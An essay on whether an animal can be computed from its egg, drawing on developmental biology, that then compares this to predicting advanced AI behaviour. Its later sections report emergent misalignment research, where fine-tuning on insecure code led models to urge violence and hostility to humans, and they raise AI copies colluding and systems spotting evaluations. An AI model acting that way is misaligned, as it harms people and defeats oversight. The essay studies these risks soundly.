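In the book chapter *Development* (1995, online 2010), Wolpert suggested that the egg is not computable, though biologists would be able to simulate some aspects of development. By 2009 he was far more confident. He wrote on the website Edge that people would one day be able to take a fertilised human egg and get a picture of the newborn baby in every detail, including any abnormalities, and to programme an egg to grow into any shape they wanted.

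That year he made a bet with Rupert Sheldrake, a biologist known for his unorthodox views. Edge's *What can DNA tell us?* (2009) gives the terms. Wolpert bet that by 1 May 2029, biologists will be able to take the genome of a fertilised egg from at least one animal or plant and predict from it "all the details of the organism", including any abnormalities. If the result isn't obvious, the two men agreed to ask the Royal Society to decide. The winner gets a case of 2005 port. Both men accepted that nobody could make such a prediction in 2009.

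The bet sets a harder task than the 1994 question, because it gives the predictor only the genome, without the proteins and RNA, and asks for every detail. But one success is enough, so Wolpert's side could choose the simplest animal available. Even so, he seems to have expected to lose. In April 2010, in Web of Stories' *Exciting ideas that ought to be researched*, he said he didn't think biologists would manage it in 20 years, but they would in 40. He explained that a single skin cell probably contains 10,000 different proteins, some in a few copies and some in a million, and that many of them interact. That makes about 50 million possible pairs, before counting larger groups. Wolpert died in 2021, and the bet is still open.

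In his statement of his side of the bet with Wolpert, which GMWatch reposted from New Scientist, Sheldrake first doubted that biologists could work out a protein's shape from its genes. Genes specify the order of the units in a protein chain, which then folds into a complicated shape. This objection has weakened, because programs now predict the folded shapes of many proteins well. But they do so largely by drawing on thousands of structures that chemists had already measured, rather than calculating the fold from physics. Sheldrake also believes in "morphic resonance", a kind of memory in nature through which past organisms influence present ones. Biologists have found no good evidence for it, but the case for betting against Wolpert doesn't depend on it.

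Sydney Brenner, a pioneer of molecular biology, had gone further, telling a scientific meeting that people would one day compute a mouse from its DNA sequence alone. In Web of Stories' *Are organisms computable by their DNA?*, recorded in 1994 with Wolpert listening, he corrected himself by saying he should have said DNA and some initial conditions. A fruit fly egg shows why the initial conditions are needed.

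### From one cell to a body

Nearly all the cells in an animal have the same genes. A nerve cell differs from a skin cell because different genes are on. When a gene is on, the cell copies it into RNA and usually makes a protein from the copy. Some of these proteins attach to the DNA beside other genes and switch them on or off, so one gene can control several others, which can control more.

In the fruit fly, this starts before fertilisation. The mother's cells place RNA from a gene called *bicoid* at one end of the egg, and that end becomes the head. The fly's genome doesn't determine which end this will be, which is why Brenner needed initial conditions. After fertilisation, the embryo makes protein from the RNA, and the protein spreads, leaving a lot at the front and very little at the back. Different genes turn on at different concentrations of this protein. Rosenberg describes how it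 controls about 25 other genes in stages. One group marks out broad regions of the body, another divides them into segments, and another gives each segment a front and a back.

Cells also affect their neighbours. In a sea urchin embryo, a few small cells at the bottom, called micromeres, carry a protein called Delta. Delta sets off a reaction in the cells touching the micromeres, and this reaction switches on a gene for making pigment cells. *Encoded Network Logic for Embryonic Development* (2013), a talk by the biologist Eric Davidson, reports that embryos without this signal have no pigment cells.

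Gene activity alone doesn't give an embryo its shape, because tissue also has to bend and move. On the underside of a young fly embryo, a strip of cells narrows at the outer surface, and the tissue folds inwards. The Simons Foundation's *Computing the Egg* describes an earlier stage, when the cells beside a growing fly egg empty their contents into it. A mathematician who saw the data recognised a puzzle about two connected balloons, in which the smaller one usually empties into the larger because its pressure is higher. A model based on surface tension then predicted what the biologists had seen. Because folding and movement change which cells touch, and therefore which cells receive signals, nobody can calculate all the gene activity first and add the shape afterwards.

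All of this happens despite a good deal of randomness. A cell may have so few copies of a molecule that chance noticeably changes the number. Several mechanisms keep these errors from growing. Many genes respond to whether there is enough of a protein, so a little more or less changes nothing. Some genes, once on, help keep each other on. *From Genes to Gonads*, a review of sea urchin research, explains that such loops lock a cell into its course. Neighbouring cells can also exchange signals that bring them into step, so one unusual cell has little effect on the tissue.

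### A worm with a complete family tree

Biologists can predict the embryo of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long, in more detail than any other. John Sulston and his colleagues followed every cell division in live worms under the microscope, and in 1983 they published the complete tree of divisions for the embryo. In the usual form of the worm, development produces 1,090 cells other than those that make eggs and sperm. Exactly 131 of them die along the way, which leaves 959. From this tree, a biologist can predict which nerve cells will descend from a given cell in an early embryo and which of its descendants will die.

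Sulston and his colleagues worked out this tree by watching, not by calculating it from the egg. Biologists didn't have the worm's genome until 1998, fifteen years later. The tree also doesn't show what makes each cell develop as it does. In 1987 two researchers swapped the positions of two early cells that normally have different descendants, and the worm developed normally because each cell took on the role that went with its new position. The tree is the same in every worm partly because each cell normally has the same neighbours.

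### A sea urchin's genes, hour by hour

Peter, Faure and Davidson came closer to what Wolpert had in mind in *Predictive computation of genomic logic processing functions in embryonic development* (2012). They modelled how about 50 genes control each other in the part of a sea urchin embryo that becomes the gut, skeleton and muscles, over the first 30 hours of development. The 2023 review *Self-Organization and Genomic Causality in Models of Morphogenesis* calls Davidson's approach the most successful account of the early development of a complex organism.

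In the model, each gene is either on or off, and a rule determines which. A typical rule is that gene A is on if genes B and C were both on three hours earlier and gene D was not on two hours earlier. The computer starts with the substances the mother left in the egg, applies all the rules in each of four regions of the embryo, then moves forward an hour and applies them again.

The researchers compared the model's results with real embryos. According to Davidson's talk, the model was right in 130 of 132 cases (33 genes in four regions) between hours 18 and 30. Hour by hour, they checked 2,772 combinations of gene, region and time and found very few significant discrepancies. When they changed the three-hour delay to four hours, the model got the timing of many genes badly wrong.

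Peter and colleagues also altered the model to match earlier experiments on embryos. As in real embryos, removing Delta from the micromeres kept the genes for the neighbouring tissue from switching on. They then simulated a 1935 transplant in which the Swedish biologist Sven Hörstadius moved micromeres to the top of a sea urchin embryo, and the embryo grew a second gut there. When they gave cells at the top of the model the starting conditions of micromeres, the surrounding cells switched on the genes for a second gut, in the right order moving outwards.

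Davidson's group wrote the model's rules after years of switching off genes in real embryos to find out what each one controlled, so the result, though impressive, isn't a calculation from the contents of the egg. When the model reproduces the normal pattern, it mainly shows that the rules are consistent and that little is missing. The transplant is a better test because the rules had to work in a place where those genes are normally off, though everybody already knew the answer. The Node's *The in silico metamorphosis of the best known metazoan GRN* (2012) points to a test that would have been even better. The model implied that removing Delta would affect two further genes, and nobody had yet checked this.

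The model also predicts only gene activity, not the embryo's shape. According to the paper's abstract, the researchers supplied the embryo's changing geometry and the speed at which genes act. Because the model needs the cells' positions as input, it can't predict how the gut folds. Davidson told Caltech's press office in 2012 that a complete model of the embryo was just a matter of time, effort and resources. Researchers have since modeled more genes and regions of the embryo, but they haven't produced a program that simulates a sea urchin's development from egg to larva.

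### Sea squirts and flies

Sea squirts, or ascidians, are in some ways a better choice, because their embryos have few cells and are very alike. Even distantly related species share the same pattern of early cell divisions. Léo Guignard and his colleagues filmed sea squirt embryos, measured every cell, and found that even the area of contact between two particular cells is nearly the same from one embryo to the next. This area matters because a cell receives a stronger signal when more of its surface touches the signalling cell.

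In *A digital twin reproducing gene regulatory network dynamics of early Ciona embryos*, Tokuoka and Satou (2023) wrote rules for the 13 genes that turn on when the embryo has 32 cells. They considered 18 substances that might control these genes. Each can be present or absent, so there are 2¹⁸ (262,144) combinations, far too many to test. They tested some and chose the simplest rule that fitted all the results.

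According to one of the earlier rules, certain conditions should have switched on a gene called *Nodal* in 16-cell embryos, but it stayed off. Tokuoka and Satou reasoned that something must be missing at that stage, and found another gene whose product *Nodal* needs. They then used the corrected rules to work out how to make 16-cell embryos switch on only two of the 13 genes, *Otx* and *Nodal*. They made this prediction before anyone had seen the result, and it proved correct in real embryos. But they warn that the altered cells may not develop like the normal cells they resemble.

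In *The “computable egg”*, Biasuz, Leggio and colleagues review this kind of work with Wolpert's question in mind. They find that better imaging, single-cell measurements of gene activity and measurements of force are making it possible to combine genes and mechanics in one model. But these models are only starting to explain in physical terms how the genome controls what each cell does.

Some of the best data come from fruit flies. *Cellular resolution models for even skipped regulation in the entire Drosophila embryo* (2013) used an atlas with the positions of 6,078 nuclei and the activity of 95 genes, measured at six times over 50 minutes. Its models used the activity of other genes to predict where one gene would be on across the whole embryo, including after researchers had altered that gene's regulators. This is much less than predicting an embryo from an egg, because the models need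 the activity of the other genes at the same moment.

In late 2025 engineers at MIT reported a model of a later stage, when the fly embryo begins to fold. They fitted the model, which does not include genes, to films of other embryos. It then predicted how each of about 5,000 cells in a new embryo would move and change neighbours over roughly an hour, with about 90 per cent accuracy. This is among the most detailed forecasts of a moving embryo so far.

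Theorists still tend to treat the parts of the problem separately. In *Marr's three levels for embryonic development*, Brückner and Tkačik (2025) discuss how cells acquire different fates in the right places, assuming for simplicity a fixed number of cells in fixed positions. They say that including cells that divide, die and move, as cells in every real embryo do, would be a major step forward.

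### Three grounds for a prediction

A correct prediction about an embryo can rest on different kinds of knowledge. Someone might compute the outcome from the contents of the egg, as Laplace's mind would. Someone who knows part of the mechanism might work out what will happen if that part changes. Or someone might predict the outcome just from having watched earlier embryos of the same species.

| Prediction | What it mainly rests on |
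|---|---|
| A hen's egg will hatch after about 21 days | Earlier embryos |
| A particular cell in a worm embryo will die | Earlier embryos |
| A child with two faulty copies of a certain gene will have cystic fibrosis | Earlier patients, with some knowledge of the mechanism |
| Fly cells will move in a certain way during folding | Films of earlier embryos |
| Altered sea squirt embryos will switch on *Otx* and *Nodal* early | Part of the mechanism |
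| All the details of an animal, from its egg alone | Computing from the egg, which nobody has done |

The most reliable predictions about an embryo, including those made from its DNA, depend on knowing how earlier embryos developed. Doctors can predict cystic fibrosis from DNA, for example, because they have examined many patients with the same faulty gene. When they find a genetic change that nobody has seen before, they often can't say whether it will cause harm.

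Suppose a ship brings back a living egg from an animal that nobody has ever seen. Biologists could read its DNA, notice that it closely resembles the DNA of sea snails, and predict with some confidence that the egg will grow into something like a sea snail. They would still be relying on their experience with sea snails. If the egg had no known relatives, they would probably keep it in a tank to see what it grew into.

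Partial knowledge of the mechanism can let biologists predict the effects of changes that nobody has tried, as with the sea squirt recipe. But such predictions usually concern a few genes over a few hours, and they depend on the rest of the embryo behaving normally.

### Why eggs of the same species turn out alike

Earlier embryos are a useful guide to later ones partly because small differences between eggs tend not to produce different animals. In 1942 the biologist Conrad Waddington gave the name canalisation to the tendency of development to reach the same outcome despite genetic and environmental disturbance. He later pictured development as a ball rolling down a hillside with valleys. The ball rolls back to the valley floor after a gentle push, but a hard enough push sends it into the next valley.

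Embryos can recover from large disturbances. In 1891 Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a sea urchin embryo that had divided only once, and each cell grew into a complete, smaller larva rather than half of one.

The fruit fly's *bicoid* protein lets us put a number on this. Its concentration falls off roughly as

C(x) = C₀e^(−x/λ),

where x is the distance from the front, C₀ is the concentration there, and λ is about a fifth of the length of the egg. Suppose a gene is on wherever the concentration is above some threshold θ. Its region then ends where C(x) = θ, at x = λ ln(C₀/θ). If the mother supplies twice as much *bicoid*, C₀ doubles and the boundary should move back by λ ln 2, which is about 14 per cent of the length of the egg. That would give the fly a seriously oversized head.

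When researchers bred mothers with extra copies of *bicoid*, the boundaries moved back, but by less than this formula predicts. Other genes partly compensated. Later, more cells than usual died in the oversized regions, and many of the embryos became normal flies.

Tokuoka and Satou looked for the same kind of protection in their sea squirt rules. In 100 cases, they removed a rule's requirement for a particular regulator. In 55 of these, the model's pattern of gene activity stayed the same because the other regulators already provided enough information. They confirmed one of these results in living embryos by changing the DNA beside *Nodal*.

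Lecuit's lectures *What is the biological information?* describe an imaginary map in which each point stands for one combination of quantities, such as how fast a substance spreads and how strongly cells stick together. Each region of the map gives one form of animal, so many different combinations can produce the same form. An embryo in the middle of a large region can keep its form despite considerable disturbance, but near a border a tiny change may produce a different form.

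Canalisation also hides genetic differences that can show up later. In 1998 Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist studied flies with a shortage of Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins keep their shape. Some of these flies had deformed eyes, legs or wings, and the type of deformity depended on the stock they came from. The flies already carried the genetic differences, which had no visible effect when there was enough Hsp90. So a biologist who has watched thousands of normal flies may still wrongly predict how the next one will develop if something weakens canalisation.

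### Identical crayfish that differ

Canalisation doesn't fix every trait. All known marbled crayfish are female and reproduce without males, so sisters are genetically identical apart from rare mutations. In 2008 Günter Vogt and his colleagues reported that sisters raised under the same conditions differed in growth, behaviour, lifespan and number of sense organs. In one group, the heaviest reached about twenty times the weight of the lightest. Competition for food may explain part of the gap in weight, but it probably doesn't explain the marbled pattern on the shell, which was different on every animal.

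These animals show why a genome alone is not enough to predict every detail. A method that uses only the genome must give the same answer for two sisters with the same genome. If their shells differ, the answer is wrong for at least one of them, however powerful the computer. A full description of each egg might allow better predictions, since no two eggs are identical molecule for molecule. But some of the differences between sisters probably come from chance events after fertilisation, and chaos may magnify some of these. Others come from small differences in the surroundings, which a description of the egg would not include.

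Wolpert needed only one success, so his side might choose a less variable animal, the obvious candidate being the worm, with its 959 cells. But when researchers mapped the nervous systems of eight genetically identical worms in 2021, they found many connections between nerve cells that only some of the worms had, even apart from differences due to age. If "all the details" includes the wiring of the nervous system, the genome isn't enough to predict the worm either.

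Every one of Vogt's crayfish still had claws, a tail and ten legs in the right places, as anyone who had seen a few crayfish could have predicted.

### Frog cells that do not make a frog

Xenobots show how much the normal development of embryonic cells depends on their surroundings. They are clusters of living frog cells, less than a millimetre across, which a team including Joshua Bongard and Michael Levin first described in 2020. The researchers took skin and heart muscle cells from frog embryos and shaped them to designs found by a computer search. When the heart cells contracted, the clusters crept along the bottom of a dish.

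The next year the team used only skin cells and let them arrange themselves. The cells formed balls and grew the beating hairs that frogs normally use to move mucus over their skin, and the balls used these hairs to swim. Some balls pushed loose frog cells into piles, and the piles became new swimming balls. The team hadn't altered the genome, and in an ordinary embryo the same cells would have become a tadpole's skin.

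Embryologists had long known that such pieces of a frog embryo round up into balls, but what the balls did was more surprising. Someone who had watched a million frog eggs develop in a pond would have had no reason to predict a swimming ball that builds copies of itself. Experience of a species covers only the conditions in which people have seen it develop. A frog's genome is compatible with forms that no frog has ever had, and people find out which ones mostly by experiment.

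### Computing, predicting and understanding

Philosophers have drawn different lessons from Wolpert's question. When Rosenberg wrote in 1997, most philosophers of biology accepted that living things consist only of molecules, but held that the best explanation is often at a higher level, such as the cell. For example, the way chromosomes move when cells divide explains why a child gets one of each parent's two copies of a gene, and listing every molecule involved would only obscure the explanation. Rosenberg argued that development is different because biologists studying it need to explain facts about cells, and the explanations come from molecules.

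He saw that "computable" could mean too little. If an egg is a physical machine, some rule leads from its molecules to the embryo, but even someone who believed in a special life force could accept this by writing the force into the rule. So he required that the rule ultimately mention only molecules, and that it be simple enough to explain many different animals by combining a fairly small stock of genes in different ways.

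Rosenberg's best evidence was a fly gene called *eyeless*. Walter Gehring's team switched it on in other parts of the body, and the flies grew extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae. The matching mouse gene had the same effect. Gehring estimated that about 2,500 genes take part in building an eye, and that *eyeless* directly or indirectly controls them all. Rosenberg concluded that if switching on one gene can create an eye, the eye's creation must be computable, at least in principle.

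But knowing which gene triggers an eye doesn't tell biologists how to build one. Gehring could predict the extra eyes because flies have eyes, and the cells of a fly's leg contain everything needed to make one once the gene is on. Rosenberg answers that cells come from earlier molecular processes, so biologists will have to explain them too. He may be right, but so far this is only a hope. He also concedes that if the 2,500 genes combined according to 2²⁵⁰⁰ different rules, a number with 753 digits, nobody could compute the eye for any practical purpose.

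Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian and philosopher of science, thought that Rosenberg had accepted too much of Wolpert's wording. Her criticism has three parts:

- Wolpert moved from understanding development to computing it, as if they were the same.
- He treated the DNA sequence and the location of all proteins and RNA as a total description of the egg.
- "Computable", "predictable" and "possible to represent as an algorithm" are different things, and Rosenberg used them as one.

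Cases that support her are easy to find. A farmer can predict when a chick will hatch without understanding how it develops. Biologists may understand quite well why the shells of marbled crayfish vary, yet be unable to predict the pattern on the next one. If a computer simulated every molecule in an egg and correctly produced a chick, the people watching might understand no more than if they had watched the egg. She is also right about the description, because a list of DNA, RNA and proteins leaves out the egg's membranes, its yolk and the temperature around it.

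Biologists disagree about what would count as understanding how an embryo develops. Brenner thought that we understand a mouse when we know the steps for building one. He contrasted this with a physicist's ideal, a single "general appendage equation" that would give a wing, a leg or a foot depending on the numbers put into it. American Scientist's review of Keller's *Making Sense of Life* (2002) says that her history of the subject shows scientists disagreeing about what an explanation should aim at.

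In *How molecular is molecular developmental biology?* (2001), Laubichler and Wagner reply to Rosenberg that modern genetics has made higher-level descriptions more important in explaining development, not less. The sea urchin model, which came eleven years later, supports each side in part. Peter and colleagues conclude that it explains a complex process of gene activity solely in terms of the instructions in the genome, as Rosenberg had hoped. But the model's rules also depend on which region a cell is in and which cells are next to it, and the researchers had to get this information by looking at embryos.

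## What the embryo comparison shows about artificial systems

Biologists can't compute an animal from its egg, but they can predict a great deal about it because they have watched earlier eggs of the same species. People who wonder whether anyone can show in advance that a superintelligent system is safe could draw opposite conclusions from this. A pessimist would argue:

1. A full description of a fertilised egg doesn't let us predict the adult.
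2. A design stands to a superintelligent system as an egg stands to an adult.
3. So a full description of the design doesn't let us predict what the system will do.
4. So nobody can know beforehand that the system will be safe.

An optimist would argue:

1. Embryos reliably develop true to type, although nobody can compute how.
2. So a process can have a reliable outcome even if nobody can predict the details.
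3. So a superintelligent system could be reliably safe even if nobody can predict its conduct in detail.

The optimist is right that the pessimist's last step doesn't follow. Nobody can predict every feather of a chick, but a farmer knows before it hatches that it won't be a duckling. However, the optimist has shown only that a system could be safe, and advance assurance also requires good reasons to believe that it is. We have such reasons for embryos, but it is much less clear that we could have them for a superintelligent system.

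### Where the comparison comes from

Nobody seems to have published either argument in this form. The versions above combine biologists' work on eggs with AI researchers' work on prediction.

De Garis wrote about both embryos and dangerous machines, but none of the five arguments that 33rd Square lists from his 2012 essay compares the two. They concern the machines' superior intelligence, their complexity, the politicians who would ban them, damage from cosmic rays, and the unpredictability of artificial evolution. In his 2008 paper, de Garis treats embryology as a manufacturing method. Once biologists understand how one cell grows into an animal, he expects engineers to build machines in the same way. The 2001 version of his book, also called *The Artilect War*, opens by treating the embryo as a reason for confidence. Nature turns molecules from a pregnant woman's food into an intelligent,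 conscious baby, so de Garis thinks science will eventually manage something similar.

Other writers come closer to the embryo comparison. Sloan (2025), in *How the universe stores information*, remarks that people can read the whole human genome and every number in an AI model, but that both turned out to be very hard to interpret. He isn't writing about safety. Bianchini, in *The problem of prediction*, compares AI with synthetic biology, in which engineers redesign living things. Bieger, Thórisson and Wang come closest in a short 2015 paper, *Safe Baby AGI*, where they say that nobody can predict the medium- to long-term behaviour of a system that learns in a complex world, even with its full source code, "just as with humans". But their comparison is with a growing child, not an embryo.

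### What corresponds to the egg

The pessimist's second premise is vague until we know what "a design" includes. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) starts from the description a scientist would write down and counts everything after it as development. On that reading, the egg corresponds to the code alone. The premise is then true but not very interesting, because the same code can produce a network that plays chess or one that writes French, depending on the training data.

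A hen's egg hatches into a chick even if a duck sits on it, because the surroundings supply mainly warmth and air. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) explains that a genome encodes processes that cells carry out as they respond to each other, rather than a blueprint of the body. Training code also describes a process, but most of what a network learns comes from the data. A fairer counterpart to the egg is therefore the code together with the data, the order of the training examples, and the network's random starting weights.

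Most of a system's development is over once its weights are finished, so an assessor who has them is more like a doctor with a grown patient than a biologist with an egg. The patient may still be hard to understand, but the doctor can examine her, while the biologist has to predict an adult who doesn't exist yet. The pessimist's argument is therefore much stronger against assurance before training than against assurance before release.

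### One heart and absolute power

One could predict of a fertilised human egg that any child born from it will have one heart. One could also predict that the child, once grown, would use absolute power well if he or she ever had it.

Any doctor would make the first prediction with great confidence without reading the egg's DNA. The heart starts as two tubes that have to move together and fuse, and biologists who kept the tubes apart in chick embryos got two beating hearts. Doctors can make the prediction without considering this process because billions of people have been born and, apart from extremely rare cases such as some conjoined twins, each has had one heart.

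The second prediction would be rash, even if the doctor knew the position of every molecule in the egg. Very few people have had anything like absolute power, so there are few cases to learn from. People also disagree about what it means to use power well, but not about how to count hearts. And a person's conduct without power may be a poor guide to their conduct with it. The philosopher Seneca tutored the future emperor Nero and later wrote him an essay in praise of mercy. Ancient writers thought that Nero's first years as emperor went fairly well, but he later had his mother killed.

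Some predictions about AI systems are like the one about the heart. Another large language model trained on ordinary text will almost certainly write grammatical English, because hundreds of earlier models have done so. The prediction that a superintelligent system will never cause a catastrophe is much more like the one about power, because it concerns what the system will do with abilities and opportunities that no earlier system had.

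People rarely try to make the second prediction about each other. Most countries have courts, elections and limits on terms of office so they don't have to find someone they could trust with absolute power. The equivalent for AI is to limit what a system can do and prove that the limits hold. This would help greatly if the limits could withstand a system cleverer than the people who set them.

### Why embryos are reliable

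Embryos develop reliably because animals that develop badly rarely leave offspring, so for hundreds of millions of years natural selection has favoured genes that keep development on course despite small disturbances. Separately, we are confident in embryos because people have already seen an enormous number of them develop. The first superintelligent system would have neither this history of selection nor a record of earlier cases.

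If training is a kind of selection, it can make an outcome reliable only in the conditions where it operated. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* takes this view of training, in which a network starts with many random weight patterns and the ones that work well become stable. Evolution has the same limit. It had provided human embryos with no protection against the sedative thalidomide, because none had been exposed to it before. From the late 1950s, doctors gave the drug to pregnant women with morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies had deformed limbs or other defects.

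An organism can also develop reliably into something that harms others. A cuckoo's egg in a reed warbler's nest develops as dependably as the warbler's own eggs. Soon after hatching, the blind, naked chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest. Selection made this behaviour reliable because it helps cuckoos. Training that rewards a system for finishing tasks, or for pleasing the people who grade it, could make a harmful disposition equally stable.

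The makers of a superintelligent system would at least have experience with weaker models, much as biologists with an unfamiliar egg might have experience with sea snails. How useful that experience is depends on whether the traits that matter stay the same as models become more capable.

### Reading, copying and rerunning a network

In some ways an AI system is much easier to study than an embryo. A biologist can't record every molecule in an egg without destroying it, and can't grow the same egg twice. Developers can read every weight in a network, save the network, and start it from exactly the same state as often as they like. They could also do something that is impossible with a person, which is to put 10,000 copies in 10,000 imaginary situations, including ones in which the system seems to have great power.

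In a recent essay comparing the safety of artificial and natural intelligence, Baldi and Segerie point out that researchers can do far more controlled experiments on artificial networks than on brains. Designers can also choose a system's structure to make an important property easy to prove, whereas an embryo's structure is the result of evolution.

Being able to read a system's weights doesn't mean that anyone understands them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that people who don't understand a model's internal mechanisms "cannot meaningfully predict" behaviours such as deception, and so struggle to rule them out (quoted in Mother Jones, 2026). Running copies of a system in imaginary situations provides evidence about how it would behave in them, but a superintelligent system might recognise that the situations weren't real.

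Copying an AI also creates a danger that embryos don't pose. Baldi and Segerie note that the copies can share information and work together. Human officials have different faults, so some may refuse to join a plot, but copies of one system all have the same faults and so lack this safeguard.

### Training as a kind of development

Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AIs as "grown, not crafted", a phrase from the title of the *Resources for Chapter 2* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott likes parts of this metaphor because even the people who build language models don't fully understand why the models work. But he warns that, like any metaphor, it also obscures things, and he points out that researchers know a good deal about these models.

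They can forecast one result of training remarkably well. A language model's average error measures how badly it predicts the next word in ordinary text. Developers train several small models, measure their errors, and fit a curve such as

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c,

where L is the average error, C is the amount of computing used in training, and a, b and c are constants. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing reduces the first term by about 11 per cent. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted the final error of GPT-4, then its best model, from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

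Developers can learn very little about particular traits from the same forecast. In one test in OpenAI's report, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of whether it paid off. Larger models had been getting worse at this, but GPT-4 did very well. The average error is easier to forecast because it combines a huge number of predictions, so individual surprises mostly cancel out. For the same reason, it can obscure the traits that matter for safety. A monstrous reply in one conversation in 100,000 hardly changes a model's average error.

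Some researchers study how a network's internal structure forms during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this work to embryology, and the study of finished networks to anatomy. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison in *Embryology of a Language Model*, using a tiny model with 3 million parameters.

For many short pieces of text, the researchers measured how the model's prediction of the next token was related to small changes in each of 16 components. This gave each piece of text a profile of 16 numbers, which they treated like the pattern of gene activity in a cell. They plotted the profiles so that similar ones lay close together. Early in training, different kinds of token, such as the beginnings of words, numbers and repeated phrases, were mixed together. By the end, they had separated into bands along a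 long, thin shape, which the researchers called a "body plan". The plot also showed a structure nobody had noticed before, a "fin" made up of spaces and line breaks.

The researchers trained the model four times, with different starting weights and data order, and its body plan developed in much the same way each time. This resembles canalisation in embryos and gives the optimist some support. But the researchers found the plan by watching the network develop, as biologists did with the worm's family tree. The bands also concern spelling and layout, which have little to do with a system's motives.

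### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and his colleagues showed that experts can badly misjudge the effect of a small amount of training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. In each of about 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with a program and received code with a security flaw, without any warning. The examples contained nothing about violence or politics.

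The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's answers included suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and calling for the end of humanity. Betley and his colleagues named this emergent misalignment. It was much weaker or absent in models trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when users had asked for it for a computer security class. The apparent purpose of the code therefore mattered, as well as the code itself.

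The model gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20 per cent of the time, and to 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance 6 per cent of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers picked the eight afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. The 6 per cent is therefore the better estimate, and it's still alarming for a model that had only learned to write bad code.

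Betley and his colleagues had tested whether anyone could foresee this result. According to Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), before publishing they gave researchers a long list of possible experiments and results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Many people said after publication that the result was obvious. One critic, quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, argued that the team had trained the model to work against people's interests in one area, so it naturally did the same in others. Owain Evans, a member of the team, cited the survey in reply.

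### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found the effect again. They then trained each of 12 open models on insecure code twice, using a different random seed each time to vary the random choices made in training. To isolate the effect, they compared each model with a copy trained on secure code.

| Model | Parameters | Seeds with significant misalignment |
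|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | both |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | both |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | one |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | one |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | one |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | neither |

In one test, the models had to complete a sentence about what they would do to someone who betrayed their trust. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun.

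These results weaken the case for using smaller models to predict a trait in larger ones. Someone who had tested only the smallest models would have seen no effect and might have concluded that the training was harmless. Even with the same model and data, the effect sometimes depended on the random seed.

Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic, calling the effect an avoidable artefact of too much training. They saved copies of each model during training and found that misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment at step 8 of 40, when it had learned 93 per cent of the skill with one seed and all of it with the other. In five of the seven cases with misalignment, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill.

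This is useful advice for companies that fine-tune models. But the researchers found the safe stopping points by testing the saved copies for a trait others had already discovered, so the method doesn't help with a trait nobody has thought to test for. Domingues and colleagues also report that some remedies only hide the problem, producing models that pass the standard tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles their training.

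Others doubt that the effect is robust. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor features of the training data, and suggested that it may partly reflect quirks of the datasets and tests. If so, emergent misalignment would be weaker evidence of deep changes in a model, but training would be no easier to predict.

To make the measurements more reliable, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and used 3,202 test items to check for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. They removed test items on the same subject as the training data to exclude failures that the training directly taught. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment misbehaved in quite different ways, so even an accurate forecast of the overall rate would not show which kinds of harm to expect.

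### Predicting a trait from the model and its data

Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and fine-tuning strengthens a malicious one. This would be a little like the fly gene *eyeless*, which can trigger the growth of a whole eye because the cells already contain everything needed to make one. Other explanations concern the intentions the data seem to imply, or the training process itself.

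*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes evidence that different sets of bad examples push models towards a shared internal pattern of general misalignment. This broad pattern seems more stable than a narrow one that affects only code, and it fits the training examples better. In Waddington's picture, the ball has rolled into a deep valley that leads to a bad outcome, so this kind of stability is not a reason for optimism.

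*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) showed that researchers could predict how aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after narrow fine-tuning, using only its internal activity as it read test questions before the fine-tuning. If the method holds up, developers could get a warning before they train. But a predictor like this presumably has to learn from models that researchers have already fine-tuned and scored. Like most predictions about embryos, it would then depend on earlier cases, and it may fail for a new kind of system.

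Values can also shift in ordinary training. *Value Drifts* (2025) traces how the values that models express change in the later stages of training. In one example, a model that had been neutral about immigration became more supportive of it. Developers can trace when such changes happened more easily than they can predict them from the data.

### Safety through upbringing

If nobody can compute an adult from an egg, perhaps safety should come from how the system grows up. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that instead of programming an adult mind, people could build a "child machine" and educate it. Bieger and colleagues turned this into a proposal about safety. They argue that:

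1. An intelligent system that learns will be shaped by its experience as well as its design, so nobody can give a mathematical guarantee of its safety.
2. It will start out with little knowledge and few skills, so at first it will be relatively harmless.
3. It won't go from harmless to deadly in a single step, so its makers will have time to notice trouble and intervene.
4. They should use this time to teach it peaceful ways of reaching its goals and the value of good relationships.

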